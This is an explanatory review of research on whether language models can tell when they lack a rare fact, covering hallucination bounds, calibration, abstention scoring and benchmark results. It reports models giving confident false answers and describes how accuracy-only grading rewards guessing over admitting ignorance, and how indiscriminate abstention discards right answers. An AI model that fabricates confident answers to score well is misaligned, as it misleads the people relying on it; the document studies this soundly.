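# Whether language models recognize their own ignorance of rare facts

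## Rare facts and what it means to recognize not knowing them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In doing so it stores many facts in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can reproduce them without looking them up. It reproduces common facts well but rare ones badly. Asked for the birthday of a little-known person, a model will often give a definite but wrong date when it could have answered "I don't know". Researchers call such a confident false statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

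Someone who sees all three dates can tell that the model does not know, but someone who sees only one cannot. Researchers disagree about whether a model's ignorance leaves any usable sign in what it says, in how its answers vary or in its internal computation. This matters in practice because a model that could detect its own ignorance could abstain, or pass the question to a search tool or a person. A developer who uses a second model as a verifier of the first model's answers also needs to know what happens when the verifier does not know the fact either. Most of the research uses short questions with a single right answer, which the model has to answer without search.

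### Why models miss rare facts

A rare fact here is one that few documents in the training data state, so a model learns it weakly or not at all. Each batch of training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in that batch more probable. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia point out that a fact's expected effect on the parameters is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A fact stated in ten thousand documents moves the parameters in the same direction many times, while later updates can overwrite the effect of a fact stated in only one.

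Training also rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. When the true continuation is a rare name, a model can score better by predicting a generic one. In the survey's example, a model predicts that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Rare facts are lost in other ways too. Networks store more features than they have dimensions to keep apart, and most of the resulting interference affects the rare features. The software that splits text into units for the model breaks unusual names into many fragments. Some sampling rules discard improbable words when the model answers, and these may include the right answer to a question about a rare fact.

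A model can sometimes work out a fact that it never learned, but many rare facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from anything else. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate after the first stage of training. The rate should be at least the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models before the later training stages, in which developers can teach a model to decline to answer.

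Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the link between rarity and error in models from 2022 and earlier. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question in two standard question sets, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

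The count of relevant documents is crude. The team read a sample of 300 documents it had counted as relevant and found that 33% contained the answer to the question and another 27% contained something related. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is evidence against the obvious rival explanation that questions about obscure things are simply harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did poorly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference there, so the causal evidence comes mainly from questions with many relevant documents.

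Kandpal and colleagues also compared document counts across five training corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one corpus tends to be rare in the others, even though different groups collected them, so a second model is less likely to know the facts that the first one lacks.

Later studies have confirmed the link between frequency and recall but also complicated it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, had a language model check that each counted document answers the question. Open models of about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more supporting documents as on those with 1 to 5. On questions with no supporting document, one of these models scored about 1%. The smallest models showed no such trend, but they answered almost no questions correctly at any frequency. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*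 (2026), a report on a new model, describes the reverse of Kandpal's deletion. Its developers found web pages useful for benchmark questions and added them to the training data, and factual scores rose. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the correlation between frequency and recall appears early in training and strengthens. But *LMEnt* (2025), which uses better estimates of how often facts occur, finds that models can recall some facts and not others of the same frequency, possibly because of when in training the facts appear.

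A model may still know something about an entity that appears only once in its training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once in the training data of OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is public. On multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance level, the models scored 54% to 68% on the one-time entities, depending on model size, and 87% to 92% on the frequent ones. Some of the one-time entities may have had more support than the count shows, because exact string matching misses paraphrases. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing it.

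### Three states behind a wrong answer

Document counts predict how often a model errs, but not why it erred in a particular case. There are at least three possible reasons: the model never learned the fact, it learned a false answer, or it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it.

The best evidence that retrieval failure is common comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question immediately. To see whether it could retrieve the fact, they asked plain questions in two phrasings and two directions (where did the band first play, and which band first played there), and required it to answer each of the four correctly most of the time. GPT-5 and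 Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they didn't reason before answering, they failed the retrieval test on roughly a quarter to a third.

Rarity reduced retrieval more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, but the share of stored facts it could retrieve fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not retrieve directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

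This corrects the older view that a wrong answer about something obscure meant the model had not stored the fact. But the rare facts came from Wikipedia articles that few people read, and developers probably favor Wikipedia in training. The near-complete storage is therefore weak evidence about facts whose only source is one obscure page elsewhere. The retrieval test is also strict, because a model that fails to recall a fact in one direction is counted as not knowing it.

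Learned falsehoods are harder to count. Training text contains errors, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that sources can give different accounts of the same little-known fact. Many correct documents outweigh a mistaken one when a fact is common, but if a fact has only one source and that source is wrong, the model has only the mistake to learn from. The test by Calderon and colleagues would normally not distinguish a learned falsehood from a fact the model never stored.

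These states should affect a model's confidence differently. If the model never learned a birthday, no date has much more support than another, so the probability spreads over many dates, repeated samples differ, and any confidence score that reflects this spread should be low. The exception is a question with a plausible default answer, like the one about the French peasant, where repeated samples could give the same answer even though the model has no evidence for it.

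A model learns falsehoods the same way it learns truths, so it should repeat a learned falsehood with high confidence in every sample (a self-consistent error), and the error may be undetectable from the model alone. When a model has stored a fact but can't reliably retrieve it, the right answer should appear in some samples or under some wordings. Low confidence is reasonable in this case, but abstaining loses an answer that rephrasing the question might have produced.

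In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, got wrong, and asked them again with paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classified the case as expressed uncertainty and did not count it as a hallucination.

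When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With one added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

Most of the apparent confabulations came from models that would admit ignorance when invited to, which seems encouraging. However, the rule is lenient, since one admission under any variant is enough to stop counting a question as a confabulation. It is also lenient about what counts as a semantic illusion. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%, and some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses where a question has few plausible answers.

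The categories also do not match the three states. Confabulation covers both missing and unreachable facts, and it would also include a learned falsehood, which persists when the question is reworded. Still, the best signal differed by type, roughly as one would expect. The model's stated doubt worked best for detecting expressed uncertainty, disagreement between samples for correcting semantic illusions, and readings of the model's internal states for detecting confabulations.

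### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence score can be a percentage the model states, the agreement among its sampled answers, or a number a classifier computes from the model's internal states. The same measures apply to all three.

Calibration is agreement, on average, between confidence and accuracy: among the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, build their argument on the gap between the two. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) writes as

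AUROC = Pr( s(x⁺) > s(x⁻) ),

where s is the confidence score, x⁺ a randomly chosen right answer and x⁻ a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The remaining two measures apply to a model that may decline to answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define coverage as the share of questions the system answers and selective risk as the error rate among those it answers. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the confidence score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

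Take two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Model B is right on 54 of the 60 answers to which it assigns 90% confidence and on 6 of the 40 to which it assigns 15%. The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. For Model A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For Model B the right answer has the higher score in 54 × 34 = 1,836 pairs. Another 54 × 6 + 6 × 34 = 528 pairs are ties, which count as half and add 264. Model B's AUROC is therefore 2,100 / 2,400 = 0.875.

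If each model can decline when its confidence is low, Model B can answer only the questions where its confidence is 90%. Its coverage is then 60% and its selective risk drops from 40% to 10%, but it declines 6 questions it would have answered correctly. Model A has the same confidence on every question, so any threshold makes it answer all of them or none.

Conversely, adding nine points to each of Model B's scores, making them 99% and 24%, would leave it uncalibrated, but its AUROC would still be 0.875 and it could abstain on exactly the same questions. This is why *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls calibration neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding when to answer.

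A high AUROC is not enough either when right answers are scarce, as they are with rare facts. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on very rare diseases, where their first answer was right at most 5% of the time. One 32-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an excellent AUROC of 0.905, yet across all the models tested, the most confident 10% of answers were only 2–18% accurate. If only 5 of 100 answers are right, even a perfect ranking makes the 10 most confident answers only half right.

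On a test that mixes common and rare facts, a score that only reflects how obscure the question is will have a decent AUROC, because models make more errors on obscure questions. That score may still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones among the rare facts.

### Two views and four questions of fact

On one view, models have a usable sense of what they know, but their answers don't reflect it. Kalai and colleagues compare them to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or wrong one. Guessing is the best strategy on such an exam, so training models for high scores teaches them to guess. The remedy would be to change the scoring.

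Yona and colleagues doubt that there is enough to uncover. They argue that recent gains in accuracy have come mostly from packing more facts into models, and conjecture that models may lack the power to separate their true answers from their false ones, so that avoiding errors by abstaining means discarding many right answers too. Both camps accept that models can be well calibrated. They differ over discrimination, and four questions of fact bear on it:

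- **Do false answers scatter?** If a model that lacks a fact gives a different wrong answer each time, asking it repeatedly exposes the ignorance. If it settles on one wrong answer, repetition makes the error look like knowledge.
- **Does stated confidence fall with rarity?** A model with a working sense of its limits should report less confidence, or decline more often, as facts get rarer and its accuracy drops.
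- **Do internal states register ignorance?** If a classifier can read from a model's activations that an answer is wrong, then the information exists and better incentives could bring it out. If it cannot, changing the scoring will mostly teach the model to decline more often, without teaching it when.
- **Do two models fail together?** A verifier that lacks the same facts may still notice that it does not know. If it has the same false answer as the model it checks, it will approve the error.

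## The view that models know their limits but are rewarded for guessing

According to this view, models carry information about which questions they can answer, but training and testing keep this information out of their answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) supplied the best-known early evidence for the first claim, and Kalai and colleagues argue for the second.

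### P(True): judging an answer

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. They found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so they made "is your answer right?" a multiple-choice question too.

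The model first answers a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" The researchers then show it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. The method requires no further training.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to improve how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, it improved again when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

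Two of the team's results are less favorable to this view. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are usually statements it finds plausible. The team also replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and accuracy fell sharply because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Rejecting every option is different from admitting ignorance, but the result fits poorly with an explanation based on incentives, because these models had not yet gone through the later training that is supposed to teach them to guess.

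### P(IK): judging a question

Calculating P(True) requires a proposed answer, but P(IK), the probability that "I know", is predicted from the question alone, and a model has to be trained to predict it. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model and checked them. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label.

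The labels record whether the model succeeded, which it can do by luck. In an example the team credits to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 is right about 75% of the time if it picks at random.

On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The team then tested it on other kinds of task, with and without training on them. These included predicting the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and solving mathematical word problems (GSM8K).

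| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on every task except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained score transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. On LAMBADA, the score was low for almost every passage, so a system that abstained on low scores would have declined many passages it could complete. Training on more tasks helped, even on GSM8K, which the team never trained on. But on GSM8K the model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so a threshold that works on familiar questions may fail on new ones.

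P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also changed with information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. The P(IK) training data contained only questions without added text, so the model had not learned to make this adjustment directly.

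A model could get a good AUROC on trivia just by recognizing hard questions. To test this, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly (650 for one model and 826 for the other). Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, at 46% against 41% for one model and 48% against 41% for the other.

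So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but not much. The team also trained each of the two models to predict what the other knew. For one model, the other's predictions were as good as its own, with an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases. For the second, its own predictions were better, at 0.872 against 0.846. P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for models of this kind, which makes it less useful when every question is about a rare fact.

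### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps, one for each stage of training. The first step concerns pretraining and does not involve incentives. They show that a model that has learned to imitate text well will produce some false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof connects generating statements to classifying them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E. Now consider a separate test, in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors chosen at random, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible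 errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Let err_iiv be the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to false statements. It can accept an error, which means the model generates that error with a probability above the cutoff. It can also reject true statements because the model gives them too little probability. Most of the missing probability goes to errors, because valid statements below the cutoff can hold only a small amount of it, at most |V|/|E|. The factor of 2 arises because true statements and errors each make up half of the test.

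The term δ measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model that gave the whole group too much or too little probability could predict text better by scaling that probability down or up. This kind of calibration applies to the probabilities the model assigns to statements, so it does not guarantee that the model is right 90% of the time when it writes that it is "90% sure".

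Birthdays show how the inequality works. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is below 1% even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. If a model with δ near zero misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% of those it generates will be false. A true-or-false question has only one possible error, so this version of the inequality gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues treat such questions separately.

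### What the bound from facts seen once assumes

The bound from facts seen exactly once applies this reasoning to facts that follow no pattern. It extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, which relied on the Good–Turing estimate. If items that occurred exactly once make up some share of a large sample, roughly the same share of further draws will be items not in the sample. For example, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same source will belong to people whose birthdays did not appear in the training text.

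A model that imitates this text has to produce birthday statements about such people at about the right rate. It can't know the dates, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Even a model that memorized every fact it saw once would make errors at this rate, because the bound uses those facts to estimate how many facts the model has not seen.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so the model cannot infer one from the others.
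- The statements in the training text are true. Errors in the text would normally make the model's error rate higher.
- Each question has many plausible wrong answers. The bound weakens when there are few.
- The model has come out of pretraining with a small δ.
- The training sample is large, and the questions come from the same source as the training text in the same proportions.

The last condition matters most for rare facts. The bound describes the average error rate over questions as they occur in ordinary text, where common facts come up often. It does not give the error rate on a test of only obscure facts, which could be much higher.

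The inequality allows an error rate of zero if δ is large enough. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but its δ is large because it models its training text very badly. Later training can therefore reduce errors if developers accept a model that is less faithful to the training text. Kalai and colleagues draw this conclusion in OpenAI's summary of the paper, where they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. They also reject the claim that only larger models can avoid hallucinations. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged their own answers better, but a small model can still avoid errors by declining to answer more often.

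### How grading rewards a guess

The second step, the comparison with students taking an exam, explains why later training does not remove the errors. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models are scored like that exam, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues compare an ideal model that always signals its uncertainty with a copy that guesses whenever it is unsure. The copy scores higher on most current leaderboards. They therefore don't think new tests for hallucination will solve the problem, because a few such tests would have little influence while the main ones still penalize abstention. They want to change how the main tests are scored. The grading argument has since become the title of the team's forthcoming article in *Nature*, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes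 Hallucinations*, according to a notice from Georgia Tech.

The change they propose is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and to penalize wrong answers accordingly. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when the model's chance of being right, p, is above the threshold t and negative when p is below it, so the model does best by answering exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. Under ordinary grading, the same guess averages +0.7.

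The two example models from the previous section illustrate what changing the scoring to this rule can achieve. Both get 60 of 100 questions right, but only Model B can withhold its 40 weakest answers, which leaves 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Model and policy | Points under ordinary grading | Points when an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A answers everything | 60 | −60 |
| A declines everything | 0 | 0 |
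| B answers everything | 60 | −60 |
| B declines when its confidence is 15% | 54 | 36 |

Under ordinary grading, Model B loses 6 points by declining the questions it is unsure about. Under the penalty, declining them raises its score from −60 to +36. Model A does best under the penalty by declining every question. The penalty rewards a model for using its ability to tell which questions it is likely to get right, but doesn't create that ability in a model that lacks it.

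A variable threshold is also more demanding than a fixed one. If the threshold t is always 0.75, training can teach the model a suitable cutoff even if its confidence scores are uniformly too high, as long as they rank answers well. If the instructions set t to 0.5 for one question and 0.9 for the next, the model's confidence must be calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches the probability that the answer is right. P(IK) is poorly calibrated on new tasks, which suggests that calibration may not carry over from one domain to another.

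### Training models to abstain

The view predicts that if developers reward abstention, models will abstain on the questions they would have got wrong. A fall in the hallucination rate is not enough to confirm this. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and training then makes it decline 30 of the 100. Even if it declined those 30 at random, its wrong answers would fall from 40 to about 28.

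| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Declines 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 48% | 40% |
| Declines mostly wrong answers | 58 | 12 | 30 | 29% | 17% |

Random refusals halve the hallucination rate, because that rate is the number of errors divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. They also eliminate 18 right answers and make the remaining answers no more reliable. A fair test of the view must therefore include both the right answers lost and the wrong answers avoided.

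The earliest methods taught abstention by example. R-Tuning (2023) has a model answer training questions, sorts the questions by whether the model was right, and fine-tunes the model to add to each answer that it is sure or unsure. This resembles P(IK) expressed in words, and it carries the same risk that the model learns which topics are hard instead of which facts it lacks. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried training a model to state its P(IK) as a percentage. They hoped worked examples would help it on new kinds of task, but they saw no major gains in early experiments, so they used the extra output layer instead.

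The effect of fine-tuning can also change as training continues. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. Measuring early in such a run could make the method look better than it is.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model's answer can disagree with its report of whether it knows the answer. One prompt asks the question directly, and another asks whether the model knows the answer, telling it to reply "Yes" only if it is sure. A fine-tuning method called ESMA is meant to make the two replies consistent.

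In one example, the original model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the same question was preceded by "Do you know the answer?" In another, it admitted it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer to the other prompt. After fine-tuning, the model named lignite under both prompts and declined to answer the second question under both.

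These examples fit the view well. The model's knowledge was the same under both prompts, so something else determined whether it admitted ignorance. But they are only individual cases, and consistency alone is a weak goal, because a model that claims to know a fact and then gets it wrong every time is also consistent. It matters more whether the model answers "No" mainly to questions it would get wrong, and how often it answers "No" to questions it could have answered.

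*Jais 3* (2026) describes a much larger effort that produced six open models for Arabic speakers, with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. The developers took the finished models of another family, K2 Horizon, and continued training them on Arabic and English text. They then fine-tuned the models and applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which strengthens outputs that pass an automatic check. They claim that the resulting models hallucinate far less than open models of comparable size.

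That claim is compatible with the view but weak evidence for it. Jais 3 may produce fewer false answers because it learned more facts from the additional Arabic text, because it declines more questions of every kind, or because it declines the questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. Only the last would confirm the prediction, and a comparison with other developers' models cannot show which explanation is correct. The type of reward also matters. If an automatic check gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, reinforcement learning rewards guessing, as do the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

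A better test would compare each Jais model before and after reinforcement learning. The developers have released the models from every stage of training, along with an Arabic version of SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. For each question that a model refuses only after reinforcement learning, a researcher could check whether its earlier answer was right or wrong.

### Whether incentives have anything to act on

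A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. One objection to the view is that there may be no such difference. When asked for a person's birthday, a model predicts a probable date whether or not it has learned the right one. If the internal process is the same in both cases, no reward can teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the birthday without also teaching it to abstain when it does.

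The proof by Kalai and colleagues may seem to support this objection, because it traces errors about arbitrary facts to the model's inability to tell valid statements from invalid ones. If a model can't tell that "3 July" is wrong, it is not obvious how better incentives could make it withhold that answer.

The reply is that recognizing a false date and recognizing one's own ignorance are different tasks. A model has to know something about Adam Kalai's birthday to reject 3 July, but to recognize that it doesn't know the date, it only needs to detect that its probability is spread over many dates and none stands out. It will still name a date if it has to answer, but a penalty for wrong answers could teach it to use that spread to decide when to abstain. The P(IK) experiments suggest that training can find a signal of this kind, though most of the signal it found reflected how difficult the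 questions were.

Another worry is that later training destroys the difference, since reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with human feedback, which at first seemed very badly calibrated. They then raised its temperature, which flattens the probabilities of all options without changing their order. The same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired calibration on three tests, so this training had exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information behind it. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning could do damage that adjusting the temperature would not repair, and developers now use far more of it than they did in 2022.

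Even if the information survives, the reply applies only when ignorance leaves the model with a spread of possible answers. If the model has learned a falsehood or relies on a plausible default, as with the French peasant, it will answer confidently and be penalized. Training on such a question can correct that one fact or make the model more cautious in general, but it won't help the model recognize the next falsehood it has learned.

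## The view that models cannot separate their true answers from their false ones

Yona and colleagues, from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, set out this view in May 2026. They use the term discrimination gap for the limited ability of confidence scores to rank right answers above wrong ones, and conjecture that the gap is inherently hard to close. Because of the gap, a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds some right answers, a loss they call the utility tax. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work as a position paper, a format for arguing a case, and most of its evidence comes from other teams' experiments.

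### Where the gains in accuracy came from

Yona and colleagues claim that accuracy has risen mostly because models store more facts, not because they are better at recognizing which facts they lack. Their main evidence comes from a set of 1,000 short questions, mostly about obscure facts. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) gave these questions to 13 models that could not search. The table shows results for six of the models, with the hallucination rate calculated from the other columns.

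| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5% | 36.9% | 24% |

The results for the two OpenAI flagships fit the claim well. GPT-5 had learned many more facts than GPT-4o, answering 509 questions correctly against 344. But when it didn't get a question right, it was only slightly more likely than GPT-4o to say it didn't know, and it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time.

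Yona and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on all questions against its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Most models are close to the diagonal because they answer nearly everything. The few that frequently decline to answer are far to the left, with few right answers overall. No model is in the top right corner, where both accuracies are high, and the paper interprets this absence as showing the discrimination gap.

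The chart's empty corner is poor evidence that models cannot separate their true answers from their false ones, because it would be empty even if every model could do so perfectly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro declined exactly the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on attempted questions would rise to 100%, but its accuracy on all questions would stay at 55.3%. It would have to know more answers to move right on the chart.

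No model was right on more than 56% of the questions it attempted. A poor ability to tell true answers from false ones would explain this, but so would the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe. The main score in SimpleQA Verified is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. One more guess raises this score on average whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore train the model to answer most questions, even if its confidence were a very good guide to which answers were right.

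The models that decline often are better evidence, but each was measured only at its default settings, which gives one data point per model. Claude Opus 4 was about as accurate as GPT-5 on the questions it attempted, and it declined 645 of the 1,000. Whether declining was worthwhile depends on how many of those 645 it would have answered correctly. At 10%, it missed about 65 right answers but avoided 580 wrong ones, which is a good result. At 40%, it missed 258 right answers, more than the 192 it gave. To find out, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it declined.

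The choice of questions may also bias the results against the models. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This favors questions that lead models to give wrong answers.

### The cost of abstention in a simulated model

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to quantify the utility tax. They drew a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer, from Beta(1.8, 1.0) for right answers and Beta(1.0, 1.3) for wrong ones. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap a lot, and the AUROC is 0.71. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, using a method that preserves their ranking, so any remaining utility tax must come from the overlap.

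Now let the model decline every question where its original score is below a threshold t. With these two distributions, the shares of all questions that it still answers rightly and wrongly are

right = 0.75 · (1 − t^1.8)

wrong = 0.25 · (1 − t)^1.3.

Raising the threshold t from 0 to 1 traces the whole trade-off curve. To cut wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model can keep only a fifth of them, so (1 − t)^1.3 must equal 0.2, which gives t ≈ 0.71. At that threshold, the model also discards 0.71^1.8, or about 54%, of its right answers. The simulated sample gave 52%, the figure Yona and colleagues report. A model that declined questions at random would have to discard 80% of its right answers to reach the same target.

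The 5% here is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At that point the model answers about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To get only 5% of its given answers wrong, it would have to discard far more of its right answers, about 97% by the same formulas.

The tradeoff is worse for rare facts because the model starts with more errors. If 60% of answers were wrong instead of 25%, and the two distributions stayed the same, reducing wrong answers to 5% of all questions would also eliminate about 75% of the right answers.

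The same calculation works for any calibrated score, and it needs only the histogram of confidence. If g(c) is the density of answers with confidence c, a fraction c of them are right and 1 − c are wrong, so

right = ∫ c · g(c) dc and wrong = ∫ (1 − c) · g(c) dc,

with both integrals running from t to 1. A histogram with most answers near 0 or 1 gives a cheap trade-off, and one with most answers in the middle gives an expensive one.

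Yona and colleagues chose the distributions in their simulation to imitate a diagram from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. That team sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did reasoning step by step before answering. The simulation thus resembles base models more than the products people use. Its recalibration step corrects the lost calibration, but if later training also scrambles the ranking of answers, the real outcome would be worse than the simulated one.

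### How much the figures depend on the shape of the distributions

Yona and colleagues also give the loss for better scores. It is about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the loss depends on the one threshold used, so two scores with the same AUROC can lead to very different losses.

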